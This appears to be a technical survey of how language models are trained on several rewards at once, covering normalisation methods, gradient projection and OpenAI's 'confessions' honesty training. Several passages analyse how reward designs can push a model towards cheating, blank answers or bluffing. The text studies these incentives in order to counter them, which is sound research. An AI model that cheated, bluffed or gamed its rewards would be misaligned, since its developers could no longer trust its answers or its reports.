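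Spooner and colleagues trained policies to control traffic lights in a simulated three-by-three grid of junctions. The reward decreased as the average delay and the number of nearly stationary cars increased. They trained one policy for all the lights together and two versions of a policy that each light applied to its own surroundings. One version used the reward from the whole grid, and the other used only the reward from streets directly connected to the light. The version with local rewards learned fastest and performed best by the end.

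This result is surprising because the proof does not apply. The local network leaves out the effect of each light on its neighbours, even though cars released by one light reach the next. Suppose a green light saves two minutes of delay on its own streets but adds three minutes further away. The full reward is then higher for red, but the local reward is higher for green. More samples cannot correct this mistake, because leaving out a reward that a part of the output can affect biases the gradient. Including a reward that the part cannot affect only adds noise.

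Spooner and colleagues measured this trade-off on a two-by-six grid of traffic lights, including rewards from lights up to n junctions away. Performance fell steadily as n grew, so noise did more damage than bias in this task. They suggest that a less noisy gradient lets training settle closer to the best solution. They ran each setting five times, and distant effects may matter more in other tasks.

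### Action-dependent baselines

The factor baseline builds on an idea from *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* (Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2018). An ordinary baseline depends only on the state, but Wu and colleagues gave each part of an action its own baseline, which could also depend on all the other parts. The product of this baseline and the part's score still averages to zero, by the same proof. Each baseline estimated the average return over the possible choices for its part, with the other parts held fixed. Wu and colleagues reported faster learning on simulated robots and on a matching task with 2,000 dimensions.

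The baseline must not depend on the part whose score it multiplies. If we subtract the heater's own reward from the heater's update, no learning signal remains. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows how to correct for a baseline that does depend on that part. The method fits an approximation to the action's value minus the baseline, then adds the baseline back before computing the gradient.

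*The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) later cast doubt on whether action-dependent baselines had caused the gains that several groups reported. The paper divided the gradient's variance into three sources: the states the program visits, the action it takes there, and what happens afterwards. Making the baseline depend on the action can reduce only the variance from the action. In simulated walking tasks, this was often small compared with the variance from later events. Where a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, the learned ones were too inaccurate to help.

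Tucker and colleagues then examined the code behind three of the earlier papers. One program, Q-Prop, rescaled part of its gradient estimate but not the correction term, which biased the estimate. With the bias removed, it did no better than a standard method without the new baseline. Another group had reported variance reductions of up to six orders of magnitude, but in their code, a baseline that depended only on the state reduced variance by about as much. The code of Wu and colleagues was not yet available, so these findings do not show what caused their gains.

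The factor baseline avoids one of these problems because it subtracts observed rewards rather than a learned estimate. It still helps only if the omitted rewards vary a lot. For example, Spooner and colleagues expect little benefit in Atari games, where almost every part of an action can affect the score.

### An answer followed by a statement about it

Parts of a language model's output can also be graded separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to write a second output, called a "confession", that admits undesirable behaviour in its main answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, a separate reward model scores the confession, and nothing the model admits there affects the reward for the main answer.

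Let y be the answer to a question x, and let c be the statement that follows. The task reward T(y) depends only on the answer, while the honesty reward H(y,c) depends on whether the statement describes the answer truthfully. The model writes the answer first, so

$$\pi(y,c|x)=\pi(y|x)\,\pi(c|x,y).$$

Let u = ∇ log π(y|x) be the score of the answer and v = ∇ log π(c|x,y) the score of the statement. The score of the whole output is u + v, and the gradient of the total reward has four terms:

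$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}[T\,u]+\mathbb{E}[H\,u]+\mathbb{E}[T\,v]+\mathbb{E}[H\,v].$$

The parts are not independent here, because the statement depends on the answer. But once the answer is fixed, so is the task reward, and the statement's score still averages to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}[T\,v]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[T(y)\;\mathbb{E}_c[v\,|\,y]\big]=0.$$

A trainer can therefore leave the task reward out when computing the gradient for the statement's words, without changing the expected gradient. This removes noise, such as when a true admission loses probability in one sample because it followed a wrong answer.

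The result depends on how the trainer grades and combines the rewards. If a grader scores the quality of the whole output, the statement can affect the task reward, and the term no longer vanishes. GRPO preserves the result if it computes task advantages separately, since these depend only on the answers in the group. If it divides the total reward by its standard deviation, the divisor also depends on the statements, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Dividing each update by the length of the whole output also makes the cancellation inexact, because the statement adds to the length.

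### Dropping the honesty reward from the answer

The term E[H u] does not vanish, because the choice of answer affects how likely the model is to describe it truthfully. If h(y) is the average honesty reward after answer y, then

$$\mathbb{E}[H\,u]=\mathbb{E}_y\big[h(y)\,u\big].$$

This term makes an answer more likely if the model describes it reliably. A trainer can remove this incentive by *masking* the honesty reward, so that it applies only to the words of the statement. If the trainer also stops applying the task reward to the statement, the update becomes E[T u] + E[H v].

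Suppose a model can solve a problem with a calculation it can retrace or with a remembered shortcut, and both earn a task reward of 1. The model describes its method truthfully 90% of the time after the calculation and 50% of the time after the shortcut. If it uses each method half the time, the gradient of the task reward for the log-odds of the calculation is zero, and the honesty reward adds 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1. The full gradient moves the model towards the calculation, and the average honesty reward would rise from 0.7 to 0.9 if the model always used it. The masked gradient leaves the two methods equally likely.

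In other cases the incentive is unwelcome. Suppose a truthful report earns a reward of 1. On a hard problem, a partial solution earns a task reward of 0.3, and the model describes it truthfully 60% of the time, for an expected total of 0.9. A blank answer earns no task reward, but the model can always truthfully report that it made no attempt, for a total of 1. The full gradient therefore favours the blank answer, while the masked gradient favours the partial solution. Similarly, if a model reports blatant cheating more reliably than borderline cheating, the full gradient adds an incentive to choose the blatant kind.

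Masking does not discourage cheating that earns the task reward. Willison (2026) quotes the developers of confessions comparing them to an anonymous tip line. The model can collect a reward for reporting its own misbehaviour and still keep the reward for the original answer. Masking prevents the honesty reward from directly encouraging answers that are easy to confess, but the task reward still has to discourage the misbehaviour itself.

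The two approaches can eventually agree if the model learns to describe every answer equally well, because h(y) is then the same for all answers and its product with u averages to zero. They continue to differ when some answers are inherently harder to describe, for instance because the model cannot distinguish its true memorized claims from its false ones.

Masking also changes the problem that training solves. Training with the full gradient aims to increase the total return. The masked update instead resembles a game in which one player chooses the answer to maximise T and another chooses the statement to maximise H for that answer. In general, the masked update is not the gradient of any single function, so a guarantee that gradient ascent improves the total return does not apply.

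### Assigning credit by relevance

The boundary between an answer and a later statement is easy to mark, but several rewards often apply to overlapping words. *Zoom-Zero* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about videos, can still use separate advantages because special tokens mark the answer and the relevant time span. In a database query, by contrast, one wrong table name can make the whole query fail.

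In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate which tokens matter to each reward. Their method, MRTPO, runs the model over its own response twice, once with the information the grader used, such as the error message from a database query, and once without it. MRTPO then measures how much the model's predictions for each token differ between the runs. If a query asks for a table called "telefone" that does not exist, the error message mainly changes the prediction at that name, so most of the penalty goes to the tokens in that name.

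If q_t is this difference for token t and q̄ is its average over the response, MRTPO multiplies the reward's advantage at that token by

$$w_t=(1-\beta)+\beta\,\frac{q_t}{\bar q}.$$

With the usual β of 0.5, a token with three times the average difference gets twice the ordinary advantage, and one with no difference gets half.

Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, which also computes a separate advantage for each reward but weights all tokens equally. On six tests of writing database queries, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2% accuracy with MRTPO and 71.6% with GDPO. When they shuffled MRTPO's weights among the tokens of each response, accuracy fell to 71.0%, so the gain came from which tokens got more weight, not from uneven weighting itself. Using one shared set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%.

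The effect on learning speed was larger in a task where a small model had to call software tools in a fixed format. After ten training steps, it used the correct format in 97% of test cases with MRTPO and in 2% with GDPO. By the end of training, the two methods had similar accuracy.

The proof for factored gradients does not cover MRTPO. MRTPO's weights average 1 over a response, but this does not preserve the expected gradient because the tokens have different scores. A model may choose the wrong table in its reasoning, long before it writes the table's name. MRTPO gives these earlier tokens at least half of the uniform advantage, but that may still be too little credit for what they caused. As with the traffic lights, the experiments suggest that a somewhat biased assignment can work better than a noisy one.

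### Why masking alone does not isolate the rewards

Masking controls which words' scores a reward multiplies, but not which parameters change. If the same weights produce the answer and the statement, an update that changes the statement can also change the answer. To first order, a small masked honesty step therefore changes the task return unless the vectors E[T u] and E[H v] are perpendicular.

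As an extreme example, suppose a single parameter sets both the log-odds of a correct answer and the log-odds that the model then says "I am sure". Both probabilities are 0.4. The honesty reward is again 1 when the stated certainty fits the answer. Since most answers are wrong, the masked honesty gradient is −0.048, which lowers the parameter and makes "I am sure" less common. Correct answers also become less common, even though the honesty reward never multiplied the answer's score. The task gradient is 0.24, so the combined update lowers accuracy if the honesty reward has more than five times the weight of the task reward.

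The task reward can affect the statement in the same way. A task step raises the shared parameter, so the model says "I am sure" more often while most of its answers are still wrong. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, use masking to train answers and stated confidence under a shared policy, and claim that neither reward then affects the other part. This is true of the direct credit each part receives, but an update from one reward can still change the other part's probabilities.

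### Conditions that do isolate them

Masking isolates the rewards if the answer and the statement also have separate parameters. For example, a developer could freeze the model that writes the answers and train a separate copy to write the statements. Both models could also keep learning, as long as they share no parameters. Wu and colleagues mention a similar arrangement, in which different networks control different parts of an action without sharing weights. Their proof that the baseline is unbiased does not require separate weights, but their formula for the best baseline assumes that the parts' scores are perpendicular.

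Separate parameters are not enough without masking, because the honesty reward depends on which answer the model gives, so the term E[H u] would still change the answer's parameters. The trainer must also avoid coupling the rewards elsewhere in the algorithm. For instance, if the trainer limits the length of the combined gradient, a large honesty gradient can shrink the step on the task.

Even with full isolation, the average honesty reward can change as the answers improve. Suppose the model makes true statements after 70% of its correct answers and 90% of its wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the average honesty reward falls from 0.82 to 0.78, although the model is as honest about each kind of answer as before. A developer who wants to know whether task training has made the statements less honest should therefore compare what the model says about the same answers before and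 after training.

If the parameters are shared, isolation requires updates that leave the other part's probabilities unchanged. For an honesty step d, this means to first order that

$$u(x,y)\cdot d=0$$

for every question x and every possible answer y. It is not enough for d to be perpendicular to the gradient of the task return. Such a step could move probability from one correct answer to another, which leaves the task return unchanged but still changes the model's answers. The corresponding condition for a task step uses the statement's scores v and must hold for every answer and every possible statement about it.

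A trainer can check these conditions only on a sample of questions and outputs, and projecting updates can enforce them only approximately. There may also be no useful step that satisfies them. If the answer's scores span every direction in which the parameters can change, only a zero step keeps every answer's probability the same to first order.

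## Experiments that normalise each reward before adding them

Most developers who train a model on several rewards add the rewards together and run GRPO on the total, rather than assigning each reward to separate words or parameters. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) argued that adding the raw rewards loses information, and proposed normalising each reward before adding it.

### How different results get the same advantage

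Suppose GRPO samples two answers to a question, and each answer can earn a task reward of 1 and an honesty reward of 1. If the first answer earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. If the second answer earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, their mean and standard deviation are both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. Winning on one reward therefore counts as much as winning on both. (Liu and colleagues divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation, which gives ±0.71 in both cases.)

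Adding the rewards hides which one an answer earned, and dividing by the standard deviation of the total then hides how far apart the totals were. Leaving out the division fixes only the second problem. The advantages become ±0.5 in the first case and ±1 in the second, but answers with equal totals still get equal advantages.

### Normalise, add, normalise again

Liu and colleagues call their method Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. For rollout i and reward k, with weights w_k, it computes

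$$A_{i,k}=\frac{r_{i,k}-\mathrm{mean}_k}{\mathrm{std}_k},\qquad A_i=\sum_k w_k A_{i,k},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}+\varepsilon}.$$

The first step compares the rollouts for one prompt on one reward, so a reward that is the same for all of them contributes zero. The second step adds the results. The third normalises A using its mean and standard deviation over all rollouts in the batch, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

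After the second step, the two answers to a prompt get advantages of −1 and +1 if one wins on one reward, and −2 and +2 if one wins on both. In a batch with only these two prompts, the third step would divide every advantage by 1.58, giving ±0.63 and ±1.26, so a win on both rewards would still count twice as much as a win on one. The third step also stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

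GDPO still reduces each rollout to a single number, however. Rearranging the formula gives

$$A_i=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\mathrm{std}_k}\,r_{i,k}-\text{constant},$$

so within a group the advantage is a weighted sum of the rewards, and answers with the same weighted sum remain tied. If one of two answers earns only the task reward and the other only the honesty reward, both get an advantage of 0, as they do with GRPO. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, where the first two earn one reward and the third earns the other, and state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages. By their own formula, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly for every rollout.

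GDPO separates such answers only if the rewards vary by different amounts within the group. Suppose one of four rollouts earns only the task reward, two earn only the honesty reward and the last earns neither. The first rollout gets 1.73 − 1 = 0.73, and the next two each get −0.58 + 1 = 0.42. GRPO would give each of the three 0.58.

Liu and colleagues also counted how many different sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO can produce more, and the gap grows with the number of rollouts and rewards. But this count mostly measures exact ties. Weighting two rewards by 1 and 1.01 would break many of the same ties while hardly changing what the model learns.

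### Tool calls, mathematics and code

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct to call software tools, using 4,000 examples and four rollouts per prompt. The models received a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, and averaged the results over five runs.

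| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

The 0% probably reflects the different ranges of the two rewards. If four rollouts are equally correct and only one has the right format, GRPO gives that one an advantage of 1.73. Without dividing by the standard deviation, its advantage is only 0.75, while a perfect tool call among three completely wrong ones gets 4.5. Differences in format then have little influence on training.

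Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. One reward was for a correct answer and the other for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for GRPO and then for GDPO.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 83.6 → 86.2 | 94.1 → 93.9 | 93.9 → 93.9 |
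| AIME | 23.1 → 29.4 | 50.2 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 56.9 |
| AMC | 64.5 → 69.0 | 83.8 → 84.0 | 85.2 → 84.3 |
| Minerva | 43.5 → 44.0 | 53.2 → 53.8 | 52.4 → 51.9 |
| Olympiad Bench | 44.3 → 46.6 | 60.2 → 59.7 | 66.8 → 67.5 |

With the smallest model, GDPO scored higher than GRPO on every test. With the other two, GDPO was clearly ahead only on AIME, the hardest competition, and GRPO did as well or slightly better on several tests. GDPO kept responses within the limit more reliably in every case. On AIME, 0.2% of the 7B model's responses exceeded the limit with GDPO, compared with 2.1% with GRPO.

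GDPO did not remove the conflict between the rewards. All three models were more accurate on AIME before training than after it, scoring 29.8%, 55.4% and 63.7% when most of their responses exceeded the length limit. In the smallest model's runs, the length reward rose nearly to its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more fully with GDPO, but with GRPO it declined again after about 400 steps.

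The coding experiment used DeepSeek-R1-7B and four sets of test problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short responses, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points and GDPO was ahead on only one set, but it produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four. On the Codeforces set, overlong responses fell from 16.9% with GRPO to 13.6% with GDPO, and bugs fell from 2.5% to 1.8%.

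### Weights and easy rewards

A weight has no effect in GDPO if the trainer applies it before normalising. Multiplying a reward by 10 multiplies both its standard deviation and its differences from the mean by 10, and normalising divides the differences by the standard deviation, so the factors cancel. A developer who wants honesty to count for more than the task therefore has to weight the normalised advantages, as in the formula.

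| Change | GRPO on the total | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to one reward | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply all rewards by 10 | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply one reward by 10 | Its weight rises tenfold | No effect |
| Shrink one reward's differences within a group | It counts for less in that group | No effect |

Even a weight in the right place may have little effect if one reward is much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With GDPO, the share of overlong responses on AIME changed by only 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.6 points at 0.5, but rose clearly at 0.25.

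Giving the easier reward, for length, only to correct responses worked better. A short wrong answer then earned nothing, whereas before it had earned as much as a long correct one. GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With the same rewards, GRPO reached only 53.3% accuracy, and 29.2% of its responses were overlong.

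This remedy does not apply directly to honesty, because a model that earned the honesty reward only after correct answers would not be rewarded for admitting that a wrong answer might be wrong.

### How the effective weights change

The developer chooses w_k, but the effective weight on the raw reward is w_k/std_k, which depends on the prompt and on how well the model already does. Olaleye and colleagues derive this for the expected update, treating the means and standard deviations as constants. If one rollout in eight earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65. The same applies to rare failures, so if seven of eight rollouts are honest, the dishonest one gets an advantage of about −2.65.

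With four rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is either 0.43 or 0.5 whenever the reward varies, so the effective weights of two such rewards differ by at most 15%. Larger groups and rewards with partial marks allow much larger differences in weight.

GDPO therefore does not maximise a fixed weighted sum of the returns. For rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, we can work out what it does maximise on a single prompt. If the model earns reward k with probability p_k, the standard deviation is √(p_k(1−p_k)), and the expected update before the batch step is

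$$\sum_k \frac{w_k\nabla p_k}{\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}}=\nabla\sum_k 2w_k\arcsin\sqrt{p_k}.$$

Normalising each reward can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy earns the task reward with probability 0.90 and the honesty reward with probability 0.60, while another has probabilities of 1.00 and 0.48. With equal weights, the ordinary sum is higher for the first policy, at 1.50 against 1.48. GDPO's objective is higher for the second, at 4.67 against 4.27, because it rises faster as a probability approaches 1. A policy that is best on every reward for every prompt stays best, since the objective rises with each probability.

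The normalisation also affects whether one reward falls while the other rises. By the covariance law, a small idealised step changes the honesty return on a prompt in proportion to

$$\sigma_H\,(w_H+\rho\,w_T),$$

where σ_H is the standard deviation of the honesty reward and ρ is its correlation with the task reward. A correlation is never below −1, so with equal weights neither reward can fall to first order, whatever their original scales. GRPO offers no such protection if the task reward has a much wider range. With three rewards the protection disappears, because one reward can be negatively correlated with both of the others.

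Liu and colleagues used equal weights in their main mathematics runs, but correctness fell at first with GDPO too. One possible reason is that a small group may not show the trade-off between correctness and length. If all 16 rollouts for a problem are correct, the correctness reward contributes nothing, and the length reward alone determines the update.

### When a reward has little left to teach

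Scaling every reward to the same spread also magnifies meaningless differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) studies this for GRPO with a single reward. It proves a lower bound on the error of a prompt's gradient estimate. For a fixed amount of noise, this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. GDPO divides by the standard deviation as GRPO does, but separately for each reward.

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, give an example with four rollouts in which normalising lets a trivial difference on one reward outweigh a real success on another. The model has nearly mastered the first reward, on which the first rollout is 0.05 below the mean, the second is 0.05 above it, and the other two are at the mean. Normalising turns these differences into −1.41 and +1.41. On the second reward, only the first rollout does well, and it gets 1.73 after normalising while the rest get −0.58.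 The first rollout's total is therefore 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32, which is lower than the second's total of −0.58 + 1.41 = 0.84.

Their remedy, stage-aware weighting (SAW), gives each reward a weight proportional to its *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation over the batch divided by the mean. The weight shrinks as the model masters the reward. SAW multiplies the raw rewards when used with GRPO and the normalised advantages when used with GDPO.

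This makes the result depend again on where a reward's zero lies, since adding a constant raises the mean but not the standard deviation. He and colleagues have to shift rewards that can be negative before they compute the coefficient. The coefficient also treats successes and failures differently. It is 2.65 for a reward that one rollout in eight earns and 0.38 for one that seven in eight earn, although both rewards have the same variance. An honesty reward that the model usually earns would therefore get less weight, even if the remaining lapses were serious.

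### Separation or different weights?

GRPO's advantage is also a weighted sum of the rewards, so GDPO differs from it only in how it weights the rewards relative to one another and how it weights the prompts. The useful comparison is therefore with methods that change these weights in simpler ways, and He and colleagues' experiments include such a comparison. The tool-calling columns show accuracy, and the last column shows the combined score out of 20 that a language model gave summaries of Reddit posts for quality and conciseness.

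| Method | Tool calls, 1.5B | Tool calls, 3B | Summaries, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

Changing the weights of the raw rewards for each batch achieved about three-quarters of GDPO's gain on tool calls with the smaller model, and all of its gain on summaries. With the 3B model, GDPO did worse than GRPO. The differences are small, and He and colleagues averaged repeated evaluations, which do not measure how much results vary between training runs.

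A stronger hint comes from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), which keeps the ordinary total and changes only the number that GRPO divides it by. It replaces the standard deviation of the total with the square root of the sum of all entries in the rewards' correlation matrix, counting only rewards that vary within the group. In the example with two rollouts, winning on one reward gives ±0.5/1 and winning on both gives ±1/2, so CorrGRPO, like GRPO, gives the two cases the same advantage.

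Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rewards for programming. The table shows the share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four tests.

| Model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO clearly beat GRPO only with the largest model, while CorrGRPO beat both at every size. CorrGRPO never distinguishes between answers with the same total reward, so changing how much each prompt contributes to the update was enough to produce its gains.

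Olaleye and colleagues also compared GRPO with GDPO on tool calls, using a 1.5B model and four rollouts. With two rewards, the average weighted reward during training was almost the same, 0.986 for GRPO and 0.985 for GDPO. GDPO's average was higher with three rewards (1.089 to 1.013) and with four (1.257 to 1.116). On new prompts, GDPO was more accurate with three rewards (0.446 to 0.397), but GRPO was slightly more accurate with two and with four.

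The third reward in these runs was for length, and it varied only between 0.61 and 0.76 among answers that earned any accuracy reward. When all four rollouts for a prompt earned some accuracy reward, GDPO's normalisation scaled these small differences up to the same size as large ones. Olaleye and colleagues suggest that part of GDPO's gradient may therefore come from noise.

Liu and colleagues' tool-calling result is hard to interpret for a similar reason. The correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward, and GDPO removed this difference while their two GRPO baselines did not. Dividing the correctness reward by 6 before adding it to the format reward might have produced some of the same gain. In the mathematics runs both rewards were 0 or 1, so a difference in range cannot explain GDPO's lead there.

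### Rewards for image captions

The largest effect comes from *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study that used three continuous rewards to train models to describe images. The first was the share of a caption's statements that were true and referred to something one could point at in the image. The second was the share of a reference caption's statements that the new caption covered. The third rewarded clear and fluent language, and it dropped to zero if the caption was much shorter or longer than the reference.

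Training with GDPO and equal weights raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, from 43.3 to 52.0. When Ye and colleagues added the rewards first and used GRPO, the score fell to 38.0. The GRPO-trained model also did worse than before training on a test of how useful its captions were for answering questions (67.0, down from 70.0) and in comparisons of overall quality (−71.8, down from −34.0).

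Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to lost distinctions between rewards. They prove that if the other rollouts stay the same, GRPO treats all reward combinations with the same total alike, while GDPO generally does not. But GDPO also changed the rewards' effective weights, and the experiment did not include a run with a fixed rescaling. The average caption length fell from 131 to 96 in the failed run. It fell further, to 81, when Ye and colleagues kept GDPO but removed the length rule, so this failure can also happen without summing the rewards first.

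### Removing the correlations as well

In *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed both how rewards are normalised and how they are added. They work at Meituan and used their method, RDPO, to train the company's language model LongCat-Flash on mathematics, code, instruction following and writing.

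RDPO first sorts the rollouts for a prompt by each reward and measures the gaps between neighbours. It compresses large gaps with a logarithm, spaces the rollouts accordingly between 0 and 1, and converts these positions into values from a normal distribution. This reduces an outlier's share of the total advantage. RDPO then *whitens* the advantages by multiplying each rollout's vector of advantages by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the rewards' covariance matrix, to make them uncorrelated before adding them.

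Whitening does less than its name suggests when there are only two equally weighted rewards with the same variance. If that variance is 1 and the correlation is ρ,

$$\mathbf 1^{\top}\Sigma^{-1/2}A=\frac{A_1+A_2}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}.$$

When two rewards have equal variance, whitening them multiplies their ordinary sum by one number. Three of the four kinds of task in RDPO's training had two rewards each, so for these tasks whitening mainly changes how much each kind counts relative to the others. A correlation of 0.5 between the two rewards multiplies a task's advantages by 0.82, and a correlation of −0.3 multiplies them by 1.20. The relative weights of the two rewards change only to the extent that their variances differ, for example because one reward is more often the same for all rollouts.

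Bai and colleagues tested the parts separately on a smaller model. IFEval again tests instruction following, and the last column shows scores on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard test.

| Training | IFEval | AIME 2024 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.64 | 59.58 | 30.10 |
| GRPO | 76.52 | 60.21 | 26.10 |
| GDPO | 78.56 | 58.54 | 24.00 |
| GDPO with the new normalisation | 81.70 | 59.69 | 27.50 |
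| GDPO with whitening | 81.33 | 60.31 | 25.20 |
| RDPO (both) | 83.55 | 60.42 | 21.50 |

Each part alone improved instruction following by about three points over GDPO, and the two together improved it by five. In creative writing, each part alone scored higher than GDPO, but the combination scored lowest, nearly nine points below the untrained model.

On LongCat-Flash, by contrast, the creative-writing score rose from 70.6 before training to 82.5 with GRPO and 89.0 with RDPO. Instruction following rose from 86.1 to 89.5 with GRPO and 90.4 with RDPO. Results in mathematics and code were mixed. On HumanEval+, a programming test, the score fell from 92.7 to 89.0 with GRPO and 91.5 with RDPO. Bai and colleagues did not train LongCat-Flash with GDPO, so RDPO's gains over GRPO could come from normalising each reward separately, from the new normalisation or from whitening.

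## Experiments that project or separate conflicting gradients

Normalising rewards changes how much each one counts, but the trainer still follows a single combined gradient. Another approach computes a separate gradient for each reward and alters any two that conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative.

### PCGrad on two gradients

PCGrad, a 2020 method for models that learn several tasks at once, removes from each gradient the component that points against the other. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPDisCo*, apply it to two rewards. When g_T · g_H is negative, the rule is

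$$\tilde g_T=g_T-\frac{g_T\cdot g_H}{\|g_H\|^2}\,g_H,\qquad \tilde g_H=g_H-\frac{g_T\cdot g_H}{\|g_T\|^2}\,g_T,$$

and the update is the sum of the two results. When the inner product is zero or positive, PCGrad adds the original gradients.

Suppose the task gradient is (3, 0) and the honesty gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (2.4, 0.8). The inner product of this sum with the honesty gradient is −0.8, so a small step along the sum lowers the honesty return. PCGrad changes the task gradient to (1.92, 1.44) and the honesty gradient to (0, 0.8). The new sum is (1.92, 2.24), and a small step along it raises both returns.

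*CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the developer choose one gradient to protect and removes the conflicting component only from the other. The table shows how fast each return changes at the start of a step.

| Update | Direction | Task return | Honesty return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2.4, 0.8) | 7.2 | −0.8 |
| PCGrad | (1.92, 2.24) | 5.76 | 0.64 |
| Protect the task | (3, 0.8) | 9 | −1.16 |
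| Protect honesty | (1.32, 2.24) | 3.96 | 1 |

Projecting the honesty gradient to protect the task makes honesty fall faster than summing the two gradients does, because the projection removes the only part of the honesty gradient that opposed the task gradient. One-sided projection protects the chosen objective but can still let the other get worse.

All four updates are weighted sums of the original gradients. For example, PCGrad's update is 1.2 g_T + 2.8 g_H. Any fixed honesty weight between 1.8 and 5 times the task weight would also have raised both returns at this point. Unlike a fixed weighting, projection recomputes the weights at every step.

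CORD can also make the gradients perpendicular at every step, even when they agree. If the honesty gradient were (0.6, 0.8), the plain sum would raise the task return at a rate of 10.8 and the honesty return at 2.8. Removing the part of the honesty gradient that lies along the task gradient reduces these rates to 9 and 2.44. The honesty reward then has no first-order effect on the task return.

### What projection removes from an honesty reward

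In the earlier example with three replies (correct and honest, a bluff, and an admission of ignorance), if each reply has its own logit, the task gradient is (0.12, 0.12, −0.24) and the honesty gradient is (0.09, −0.21, 0.12). Projecting the honesty gradient to remove the component that opposes the task gradient gives (0.15, −0.15, 0). This moves probability from the bluff to the correct and honest reply and leaves the admission's logit unchanged, which is probably what a developer would want.

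When the model does not know the answer and can only bluff or admit ignorance, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. If the developer protects the task gradient, projection removes the honesty gradient entirely and the model learns to bluff more. PCGrad cancels both gradients, so the model learns nothing from the question. To stop the bluffing, the developer has to accept a lower task return or correct the task reward.

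### Why the guarantees are local

Projection accounts only for the slope of a return at the current parameters, so a step of finite size can still lower that return. Suppose the task return is −x² and x is currently 0. The task gradient is zero, so projection removes nothing, but a step along the honesty gradient that moves x to 0.5 lowers the task return by 0.25. The return for an ability that the model has already learned well may be close to such a maximum.

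Yu and colleagues give a bound for this effect. If p is the improvement that the slope predicts for the protected objective, Δ is the parameter change and L limits how quickly the gradient can change, then the protected loss changes by at most

$$-p+\frac{L}{2}\|\Delta\|^2.$$

Improvement is certain only if the step is short enough for the first term to outweigh the second.

The optimiser can also change the direction of the step. AdamW, a common choice for language models, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. For example, an update of (2, 1) is perpendicular to a task gradient of (1, −2), but on its first step AdamW would turn that update into roughly (1, 1). The new update has an inner product of −1 with the task gradient, so the task return falls. Later steps also include momentum from past gradients, which the trainer projected at earlier parameter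 values.

A subtler problem is that projection on conflict can turn noise into a push towards the protected objective. Suppose the protected gradient is (1, 0), and the first component of the other gradient is +1 in half of all batches and −1 in the rest. That component averages zero, but projection changes each −1 to 0, which raises the average to 0.5.

The test for conflict also has limits. Its result depends on how the policy is parameterized, and in Lu and Jiang's experiments accuracy fell even though the gradients mostly did not conflict.

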